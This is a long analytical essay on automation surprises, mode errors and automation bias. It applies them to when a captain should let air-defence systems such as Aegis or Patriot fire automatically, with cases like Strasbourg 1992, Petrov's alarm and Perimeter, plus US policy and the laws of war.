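The researchers Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings developed the idea of the automation surprise. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how one usually unfolds. It starts with a small mismatch, such as when a pilot selects the wrong mode or the autopilot changes modes by itself in response to its sensors. The pilots now misunderstand what the automation is doing, but the flight still looks normal. Although displays show the autopilot's settings, the pilots usually don't notice the error until the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover.

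Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The machine acts without a command immediately beforehand.
- Its operators have gaps in their understanding of how it works.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Automatic fire meets the first condition by definition. The Aegis operators who did not fully understand how their doctrine statements interacted also met the second.

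Most automation surprises do no harm. Woods and Sarter saw many in simulators but found fewer reports of them from ordinary flights, where they seldom had serious consequences. Only a handful contributed to accidents, because skilled pilots usually compensated for the awkward automation. But a crew that has just launched a missile by mistake has only seconds to work out what is wrong, while a pilot at cruising altitude often has minutes.

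### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 from the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes what happened. The crew had planned an approach to one runway, but the controller warned of a delay, so they agreed to a different approach when already close to the airport. The captain noted that it required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

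The A320's autopilot could control a descent by angle or vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and small display window, and a button switched between them.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees downwards | 3,300 feet per minute downwards |
| Rate of descent on this approach | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
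| Height lost in 45 seconds | About 600 feet | About 2,500 feet |

The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later. *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), an English version of the French investigators' findings, states that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The investigators thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused this mode with another or entered the wrong value. They considered a fault in the autopilot's control panel very improbable but could not exclude it.

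About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it. The aircraft was 1,000 feet above the ground and losing 55 feet every second. The crew had about 15 seconds before reaching the ground, when they would have had more than a minute at the intended rate.

The pilots had also never flown together, spoke little, and left out required callouts. They had 162 and 61 hours on the A320. Both were concentrating on getting the aircraft back in line with the runway. The letters showing the active mode were next to the number in the window, but neither pilot seems to have taken them in.

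The captain also knew that an autopilot could descend too fast. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), he had reported another A320 that reached a descent rate of 5,000 feet per minute seven weeks earlier. He overrode the autopilot that time and levelled off safely, so he had the skill to stop such a descent. But at Strasbourg he probably didn't realise in time that he needed to.

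### Mode error in the simulator

At MIT, Johnson and Pritchett recreated the suspected Strasbourg error for *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995). Twelve airline pilots, with an average of 9,800 flying hours, each flew four simulated approaches in poor visibility. The pilots called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter playing the copilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly chose vertical speed mode, and the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet per minute.

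One pilot noticed immediately and identified the wrong mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet, soon enough to avoid a crash. Six didn't act until they were about 500 feet above the ground, which the researchers judged too late, and four did nothing before the aircraft hit the ground.

All 12 pilots noticed the fast descent, but most didn't understand it. Some asked for a slightly shallower angle, as if the aircraft were still in flight path angle mode. Many hesitated because they were confused or thought the aircraft had to dive to stay on the path they had chosen. Only two noticed the mode indicators, and they did so after they had acted.

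Trained A320 crews are probably at less risk than the pilots in the experiment, none of whom had flown the A320 or used flight path angle mode before. But Johnson and Pritchett also describe two A320 crews who made the same error on real approaches, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, and recovered.

Seven of the eight pilots who acted took manual control without knowing what was wrong. An Aegis crew can similarly turn the firing key to red, which stops further launches whatever the cause of the problem. But this would also stop the ship from firing at real missiles, so a crew under attack would have more reason to hesitate than a pilot.

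Woods and Sarter had studied mode errors more broadly in earlier work. In one of their experiments, 20 airline pilots spent an hour on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown that type of Boeing 737 regularly, and six were finishing their training on it. They handled routine tasks well but did much worse when asked about unusual ones:

- Sixteen of the 20 left out a vital step when describing how to abandon a take-off at low speed. They said they would pull the throttles back, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed them forward again.
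- Seven could not name any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the landing signals.
- When the signal that guides the descent failed, some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which it had vanished.

The researchers had told the pilots not to hurry when entering commands, so the pilots' mistakes came mainly from gaps in knowledge. They would have had less time to think in a real emergency. The second finding is especially worrying for anyone who relies on a veto, because a person who does not know how to leave a mode is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene.

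Later automation did not solve the problem. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) found that mode errors and surprises still occurred in full simulated flights of the A320, then among the most automated airliners. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's automation did more by itself and its parts depended more on each other.

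Mode errors could happen just as easily on the captain's ship in the strait. In semi-automatic mode, a sailor who doubts the friendly label on a low, fast track can sensibly remove it so that somebody will take another look. But if the captain has just switched to Auto-Special and the track meets the rule's other conditions, removing the label makes the ship fire. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 made a similar mistake, if Hawley's account is right.

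### Losing track of the situation

People who only watch a machine work tend to know less about the situation than people who do the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. SA Technologies (2000), the engineer Mica Endsley's consulting firm, describes it as difficulty keeping track of both the automation and the thing it controls. A person with this problem is slower to detect a failure and then slower to understand it.

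In a laboratory experiment in the 1990s, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by following stored rules. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost much less of that grasp. This is an argument for leaving some decisions to the crew, for example by automating fire against cruise missiles while people still decide whether to fire on aircraft.

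The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. They were building a mental record of recent events, predictions and decisions. A person who has to intervene suddenly without that record can use only the little information available at that moment.

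A crew that switches to automatic mode mid-crisis has been handling the tracks by hand, so it starts with a more up-to-date picture than a crew that has been in automatic mode for hours. But that picture soon goes out of date, especially if new tracks appear every few seconds and the ship fires at them without anyone having to examine them.

Boredom causes a separate problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour, but still caught most of them. Bainbridge overstates this result when citing Mackworth's research for the claim that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to an almost unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Even a moderate decline matters, though, when a sailor could miss a missile.

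Failing vigilance mainly explains mistakes made before a crisis or during a long lull. The captain's crew in the strait has the opposite problem, because six fast objects are far too much to watch. Going from a lull to a crisis may be the hardest part, as it seems to have been for the watch on USS Stark.

### Trusting the machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, using a task similar to an air defence operator's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

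Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. If the advice was wrong half the time, it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes came in those cases, participants gave way to contrary advice almost half the time.

Taking the advice was not necessarily unreasonable. In the practice rounds, which had clear images and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, just above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, especially with no way of knowing that it is often wrong. Participants also deferred to human advisers, and changed their answers most often when the adviser was a human who had supposedly been extensively tested and trained. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an expert.

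People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to an automated system could do more harm than no introduction. However, the study measured general knowledge of AI, not training on a particular system.

Military operators probably do this task differently from the public, because they practise identification and have other sources to check, although Horowitz and Kahn see no reason why they would. The contrast between the Army's and the Navy's training also suggests that an organisation can influence how much its people trust a machine. The experiment therefore shows how readily people under time pressure take advice, but not how often a trained crew would.

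Automatic mode makes the bias more dangerous, because an operator who trusts a wrong label no longer has to order the shot.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks they don't know how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. The operators then lose practice, because the machine does the everyday work that used to keep them skilled.

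Bainbridge describes operators losing both manual skill and knowledge. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time monitoring the plant, a former expert may perform like a beginner. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they don't retain classroom teaching well without practice. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

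If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, its supervisor can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The same is true of a crew supervising automatic fire in a saturation attack.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. It was published 20 years before the Patriot events of 2003, but it describes the crews well. Bainbridge wrote that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. The Army's reliance on drills fits that description.

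The irony is partly reversed on Aegis ships. Navy crews usually make the firing decision themselves, so the skill most likely to fade is supervising automatic fire. In both cases, the crew has had the least practice at the job it must do in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to step in.

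Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, they should not build the plant.

### Why a switch in mid-crisis is harder

Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle". As events speed up or become more unusual, people have more to monitor, work out and tell each other. If the automation also needs attention, such as setup or a mode check, that work comes when people are already busiest. Turning on automatic fire during an attack means people no longer have to approve each shot, but they do have to tell everyone about the change and watch a machine that now behaves differently.

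Experiments have tested some parts of this problem more directly than others.

| Difficulty | Closest experiment | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| A crew member does not know that somebody has changed the mode | One of 12 pilots identified the mode that the experimenter had secretly selected (Johnson and Pritchett) | Whether a weapons crew would miss a spoken order as often |
| The crew has rarely practised the mode | All 12 of those pilots were new to the mode they were using | How much a few drills would help |
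| People have little time and other things to watch | Participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds (Horowitz and Kahn) | How much of this came from the shorter time, and how trained crews would behave |
| People fear for their lives | None of these experiments | The whole effect |

A captain can reduce the first difficulty by announcing the order clearly, but some people will be on the radio or concentrating on a track when it comes, and even a few who miss it can cause an accident. If each person in a watch of 12 independently has a 95 percent chance of hearing and understanding the order, the probability that all 12 do so is only 54 percent. The 95 percent figure is invented, and in practice people who hear an order often pass it on, which would improve the odds.

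### Do better displays, training and callouts help?

Many engineers and trainers would reply that clearer displays, better training and a rule that people announce every mode change would prevent many of these surprises. The evidence is good for some kinds of warning and weaker for announcements.

After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the display so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-3300". This makes the two modes much harder to confuse, though the FAA's account doesn't include figures on how many errors it prevented. MIT researchers later built a display that showed an aircraft's planned climb or descent from the side, and tested it with airline pilots on known mode problems. The side view helped significantly in some types of scenario.

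The strongest evidence concerns an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. The FAA reports that large American airliners flew into the ground while under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when it began to require the alarm. From 1979 on, it lists such accidents in only two years, 1985 and 1989. Other safety improvements may have contributed, but pilots also reported at least 35 cases between 1983 and 1991 in which they thought the alarm had prevented an accident. The alarm also alerted the crew at Gatwick. Air Inter had not fitted it to its A320s, partly because early versions had given so many false alarms in French trials.

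This alarm works well because it measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly, whichever mode the pilots think they are in. Air defence has no equally good independent check. IFF comes closest, but it failed in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases. An alarm could reliably warn a crew that the ship is in automatic mode, which would prevent some mode errors, but it couldn't identify the target as an airliner.

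The evidence on training is mixed. In the Los Angeles experiment, five of the six pilots still in training forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new instructions, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience made little difference to most other tasks, including the abandoned take-off. In a separate simulator study, pilots' performance was related to how they thought the automation worked but not to their flying hours. This supports courses that explain the machine's logic and make people use it in unusual situations. Woods and Sarter warn that airlines under commercial pressure tend to use better teaching methods to shorten courses rather than to produce more skilled pilots.

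The evidence for callouts comes mostly from accidents. Investigators thought proper communication might have saved the Strasbourg flight, and none of the MIT pilots checked which mode the supposed copilot had entered. One of those pilots suggested that crews call out each mode and value and wait for a reply. The suggestion is sensible, but Johnson and Pritchett did not test it. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) points out that researchers had mostly studied the pilot flying the aircraft and had done very little work on how two pilots monitor instruments together.

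Safety researchers also disagree about what such remedies are meant to fix. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts two views. One is that an individual has fallen short of a standard, for instance by not checking a display, which suggests more discipline and training. The other is that people and machines build understanding together, which puts more weight on design and teamwork. The Strasbourg pilots did skip required callouts, but most of the MIT pilots also missed the error, and it is hard to blame individual carelessness when so many competent people fail in the same way.

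Callouts also take time. If a captain's order and the crew's replies take five seconds, they use a third of the 15 seconds available against the supersonic missile in the earlier calculation. A captain who expects such missiles would have to announce and confirm the mode before they appear.

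## When does lack of time justify the handover?

Lack of time justifies the handover only if the machine's mistakes would do less harm than a person's delay. That depends on how many objects in the sky are real threats, how well the machine can distinguish them from harmless ones, and how bad it would be to shoot the wrong one. Automatic fire can be justified against a salvo over open sea but not an hour later under an airline route.

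### The argument from time pressure

The case for handing over has four premises:

1. A person cannot decide in time.
2. The machine can.
3. The machine's errors would cost less than inaction.
4. No slower option is available.

If all four premises are true, the captain in the strait should turn on automatic fire. But people tend to argue straight from the first one to the conclusion.

Crews often have more time than they think. The watch on USS Stark had about four minutes after the Iraqi aircraft turned towards it, while destroyer captains in the Red Sea decided in 15 seconds or less. A rushed person may also act too fast, as the operator near Tehran did in 2020, so time pressure can cause wrong shots as well as missed ones. A machine could reduce both if it identifies targets better than a rushed person does.

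The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki used a mathematical model of an engine failure during take-off to work out when a person runs out of time (*Adaptive Automation*, 2003). The pilot should brake if the engine fails below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. The model allows for false alerts and for a pilot who hesitates because the cause is unclear. According to the model, the pilot should have the final say when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

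As an alternative to a handover, Inagaki considered a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" rather than "Engine failure", which the pilot has to interpret. In an experiment, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer. This is good evidence that a handover can be justified. But a pilot at V1 has only two options and knows the speed exactly, whereas an air defence crew is much less sure what it is looking at.

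Visser (2026) argues in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* that a person should remain the final decision-maker even when speed is critical. Visser bases this on three invented missions, including a long-range strike and a search for enemy ships. None involves missiles arriving within seconds, so they do not test the situation where the time-pressure argument for a handover is strongest.

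A machine nearly always decides faster than a person, but somebody may have to turn it on first. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, pointed out that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. In one experiment, tired participants who were doing several tasks at once were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to. A captain who waits until the crew is overwhelmed may therefore decide too late.

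One solution is to let the machine take over when a condition set in advance is met. Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the plane is about to hit the ground, and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. A false alarm in that system usually causes an unnecessary climb, but in air defence it can kill an airliner's passengers.

Slower options are easy to overlook under pressure. Larry Lewis, who investigated the Patriot shootdowns, recommends "tactical patience", which means moving closer or waiting for better information before firing. According to Brookings, he wants machines to bear more of the risk, since losing an unmanned vehicle is better than shooting down a friendly aircraft. A crew that thinks a missile is about to hit it will find this advice harder to follow, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would probably have spared it by waiting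 a little longer.

### A rule for comparing the errors

The third premise requires a comparison between two kinds of error. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed making it by expected value, meaning the average result over many similar cases. They were asking whether a person or a machine should detect failures, but the same reasoning works for a track on a radar screen. It needs these quantities:

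- p is the probability that the track is a real threat.
- m_h and m_a are the chances that a human or the automatic mode fails to stop a real threat.
- f_h and f_a are the chances that a human or the automatic mode fires at a harmless track.
- L_m is the loss from a missed threat, and L_f is the loss from a wrong shot.

If a person decides, the expected loss is p × m_h × L_m + (1 − p) × f_h × L_f. For the automatic mode, m_a and f_a replace m_h and f_h. Handing over is better if it makes the expected loss smaller, which is the case when:

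p(m_h − m_a)L_m > (1 − p)(f_a − f_h)L_f

The left side is the benefit of stopping more real threats, and the right side is the cost of firing at more harmless tracks.

In an invented example, the captain's crew can deal with three of six missiles, so m_h is 0.5, while the automatic mode misses one in ten, so m_a is 0.1. The crew fires at 5 percent of harmless tracks and the automatic mode at 20 percent. If a missed missile and a wrong shot are equally bad, the captain should hand over when p is above 0.27. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad, p must be above 0.79.

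Changing m_h while keeping the other numbers the same shows how much time pressure matters.

| How often the crew fails to stop a real threat | Break-even p, equal losses | Break-even p, wrong shot ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent (nearly always in time) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 50 percent | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 100 percent (never in time) | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The last row matters most to the argument. Time pressure greatly lowers the threshold for handing over, but even if the crew can never stop a missile in time, the captain should not hand over when the track is probably harmless and a wrong shot would be a disaster.

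If the machine fires at fewer harmless tracks than the crew does, the right side becomes negative. Handing over is then better at any value of p, provided that the machine also stops at least as many real threats. Supporters of automatic fire often have this case in mind.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain and a captain can't do it during an attack. It is mainly useful for planning, because it shows which facts would change the decision. It also requires a moral judgement about how to weigh the crew's lives against those of strangers in an airliner, and the law limits how a commander may do so.

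An average can also hide the risk of many mistakes at once. Two people may misjudge a track for different reasons, but ships running the same faulty software could all make the same error at the same time. If wrong shots come in clusters, a cautious commander would want a higher threshold than the formula gives.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The probability p that an alarm is real depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying. If Patriot had labelled all nine missiles correctly in 2003 but mislabelled one in 10,000 of the 41,000 friendly flights as missiles, about four of its 13 alarms would have been false, and p would have been only 0.69.

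Suppose that in automatic mode the machine stops nine in ten of the real missiles but also fires at all four friendly aircraft. A crew that has to approve each shot acts in time against only half of the missiles, but it recognises half of the friendly aircraft. Handing control to the machine then stops 3.6 more missiles on average and causes about two more wrong shots. These numbers are also invented, except for the counts of flights and missiles.

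| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Extra wrong shots after handover | Handover pays if a wrong shot costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82 percent | About 20 | 0.2 missed missiles |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31 percent | About 2 | 1.8 missed missiles |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4 percent | 0.2 | 18 missed missiles |

A commander who considers a wrong shot ten times as bad as a missed missile should hand over only in the last case. Better identification by the machine can therefore reverse the decision, even if the crew and the missiles stay the same. If the error rate falls to a tenth, the commander can consider wrong shots ten times as bad as before and still choose automatic fire.

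However, an error rate measured in tests may not hold in war. The IFF systems on both the Tornado and the Gettysburg were faulty, and an enemy has good reason to disguise its missiles and drones. Better identification would also help the crew, who rely on the same labels. If the display is almost always right, the crew can approve shots quickly with less risk.

The same arithmetic explains why Patriot's automatic logic had suited Safeguard, the nuclear-war defence system it came from. In a nuclear war, an object falling from the edge of space was very likely to be a warhead, so p was close to 1, and missing one would be catastrophic. At Patriot's lower altitudes, p was far smaller. Heavy missile attacks would have raised it, but none came in 2003.

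### Trusting the machine

Drawing on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Montgomery argues for trusting the machine more because people under pressure rely on mental shortcuts that can mislead them. The crew of USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats and knew what had happened to USS Stark, so an attack came easily to mind. The airliner had also taken off from an airfield that Iranian military aircraft used. Admiral Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

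The USS Sides complicates this argument. It was 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes and had a less advanced radar, but its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. He later said that it "did not meet any of the threat parameters". People can therefore make this decision well, at least when they aren't also fighting speedboats. Montgomery's Patriot example also complicates the argument, because the crews trusted the machine too much and did not adjust their trust after the first shootdown.

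Montgomery describes interviews in which officers said a captain would let Aegis fire by itself only if the ship were in mortal danger. But the mental shortcuts that lead a crew to misread a track can also lead a captain to misjudge that danger. Montgomery concludes that captains must think through and practise the triggers for automatic fire long before they need them.

Montgomery doesn't fully resolve the hardest case, confrontation short of open war, such as a patrol near a disputed reef. The shortage of time is a reason to hand control to the machine, but the presence of civilians and the risk of starting a war by accident are reasons to keep a person in control. In the rule, m_h and L_f are both high while p is low, so speed alone cannot determine who should have control.

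### Trusting it only when it has earned it

Hawley doubts that a person at the console can make up for the machine's errors. Hawley describes today's automation as in a "dangerous middle ground", not reliable enough to work alone but too automatic for people to supervise well. If Hawley is right, setting f_a on the assumption that an alert crew would stop most wrong shots would make the formula overstate the value of supervised automatic fire.

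Hawley's studies before the Army fielded Patriot suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Crews in the 1991 Gulf War reported several close calls with friendly aircraft in that mode. Nobody died in these incidents, and the Army became more confident in automatic mode. Luck can make a high f_a look low, especially over a short war.

Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually, through experience with each situation, because a system that is reliable against ballistic missiles may be unreliable against aircraft. They also need practice on difficult cases to learn when to check the machine's answer. Like practising Montgomery's triggers, this preparation takes place before a crisis.

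Hawley and Montgomery agree more than they seem to. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation, and Montgomery acknowledges that Patriot's crews in 2003 expected more of the machine than it could do. They disagree mainly about what to do when the error rates are uncertain. Montgomery worries about a crew that waits while supersonic missiles approach, and Hawley about one that trusts a machine without knowing its limits. Montgomery also quotes a Navy engineer who warned in 1987 that a ship might have as many as 75 doctrine statements and that its captain had no simple way to understand their combined effect. That warning supports Hawley's caution, even for a system whose crew writes its rules.

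### Petrov's alarm, 1983

Waiting was the right decision in the best-known false alarm of the Cold War. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

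Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike in the year Petrov had to make his decision. Since 1981 the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear attack. An organisation with that instruction will tend to overestimate both p and the harm from missing a threat.

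Petrov did not know that the alarm was false, and he put the chance of a real attack at about even. He later explained that he doubted the alarm because a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Waiting was right even at those odds, because launching by mistake would have started a nuclear war. If the attack was real, launching could not have stopped the missiles already in flight. It could only have saved Soviet missiles that might otherwise be destroyed on the ground, and five American missiles could have destroyed only a small part of the arsenal.

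A machine that launches on an alarm of five incoming missiles does better than a person who always waits only if the probability p that the attack is real exceeds L_f/(L_f + L_m), where L_f is the loss from launching on a false alarm and L_m is the loss from waiting through a real attack. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 1,000 times as bad as waiting through a real five-missile attack, p must be above 0.999. The factor of 1,000 is invented, but even a factor of ten would require a probability above 0.9.

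Time pressure also didn't justify a handover in Petrov's case, because slower options existed. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars would have detected them well before impact. Petrov's job was to report the warning, and others would decide whether to launch. His judgement mattered because it kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to decide.

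### A machine that let leaders wait

A different Soviet system was supposed to relieve leaders of exactly that pressure. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leadership. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, bases his account largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. In peacetime the system lay nearly dormant. A high official would switch it on in a crisis, and it then worked through a series of conditions:

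1. Had somebody switched it on?
2. Did seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil?
3. Did the communication links to the military's general staff still work?
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Perimeter's designers said it was meant to prevent a hasty launch, although the handover looks reckless. One of Thompson's sources said that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who receives an alarm like Petrov's may want to launch at once, for fear of being killed before giving the order. Switching on Perimeter guarantees retaliation, so the leader can wait to see whether the missiles are real.

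In terms of the four premises, Perimeter supplied a slower option and replaced weak evidence with much stronger evidence, since sunlight on clouds can look like a missile launch but not like a nuclear explosion on the ground. The danger lay in cases its designers had not foreseen. If an accident set off a nuclear weapon during a crisis while communications were down, Perimeter's conditions might be met without an attack.

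Accounts differ on whether a person made the final decision. Thompson and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, both describe an officer in the bunker. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, told The Independent that the sensors would automatically launch communications rockets, which would broadcast the order to attack. RAND, an American research organisation, also describes a system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership, and discusses how it could misread events.

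An officer in the bunker may not be much of a safeguard. The officer would be cut off, with a checklist and every reason to believe that the country had been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Perimeter came too late to influence the response to Petrov's alarm. Blair dates a test to November 1984, when American intelligence observed a communications rocket and, 40 minutes later, a missile fired by remote control. In 2009, Thompson told ABC News that the system was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Perimeter's calming effect on leaders is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from people who worked on the system. No public record shows that a leader ever switched Perimeter on and then waited when he would otherwise have fired.

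### Conditions that favour a handover

The most important human decision about automatic fire is when and where to allow it. Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College study *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues that human judgement should go mainly into that choice and into the limits a commander sets beforehand. Deveraux describes rapid defence against incoming missiles as a generally accepted necessity. Five conditions make the choice to allow automatic fire easier to justify.

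| Condition | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The crew would miss many real threats, so m_h is high |
| Defensive fire | The shot can stop the harm, so a missed threat costs a great deal |
| Distinctive targets | The machine seldom mistakes harmless objects for them, so f_a is low |
| Few friends or civilians nearby | Most tracks that look like threats are real, so p is high |
| Short duration | Fewer harmless aircraft fly past while the mode is on |

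The last condition is the easiest for a captain to control. If ten harmless aircraft pass within range each hour, a ten-minute handover exposes fewer than two of them to the machine's errors, while leaving the automatic mode on for a day exposes 240.

The captain in the strait can hand over some of the six tracks and leave the rest to the crew. Suppose that each of the five low, fast tracks has a 95 percent chance of being a missile, and the higher one has a 50 percent chance. With equal losses and a crew that can stop only half of the missiles, the threshold for handover is 0.27, and all six tracks are above it. But once the ship is firing by itself at the five low tracks, the crew can give the sixth its full attention. If the crew would then fail to stop a real threat only 15 percent of the time, the threshold for that track rises to 0.75, and the captain should leave that decision to the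 crew.

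## What do military rules and the laws of war require?

A captain with good reason to switch on automatic fire still needs the authority to do so. American policy permits supervised automatic modes for defending ships and bases, and no treaty forbids them. But the laws of war require attackers to check what they are shooting at, and lawyers disagree about when a captain who has only activated an automatic mode must do so.

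### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", although many people, including some senior officials, think it requires one. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. His example is the Phalanx gun. A commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to follow. He thinks these two decisions supply the human judgement. A separate American policy of 2022 does promise a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear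 weapons.

The argument suits Phalanx, which defends only a small area. It is weaker for a mode that reaches 20 nautical miles, because the person who switches it on knows less about what may fly into range.

The senior review for new autonomous weapons has two stages, and three officials must approve the weapon at each one. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended and that its design accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

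The exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases by engaging "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations.

An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review. Its controls must show operators which actions they have to take, which the system will take, and how to turn functions on and off. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who, according to Hawley, did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The services must also test later software changes to make sure safety features still work, which matters when a navy updates its ships' software during a fight.

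The directive does not specify how far "local" defence extends or whether nearby airliners affect the exemption. It mainly governs which weapons the military may build and field. Whether a captain may switch one on in a given situation depends on the rules of engagement and the laws of war, which the directive requires commanders and operators to follow.

One of the directive's definitions does affect the captain in the strait. Like Work, the directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has already selected its target or specific group of targets. A particular flight of aircraft counts as a specific group under the directive, but a general type of target does not. Releasing the ship's weapons against the five low tracks already on the screen is therefore arguably semi-autonomous fire, even if the computer times each shot. If the release also covers tracks that appear later, the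 ship is acting as an autonomous weapon.

The 2023 text still seems to be in force. Horowitz wrote in May 2025 that it governed American policy, although the Trump administration could revise it. As late as July 2026, the legal site Just Security carried Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which called for updated definitions.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

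The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its core duties are also customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at lawful military targets, and must not aim at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
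- **Precaution:** they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

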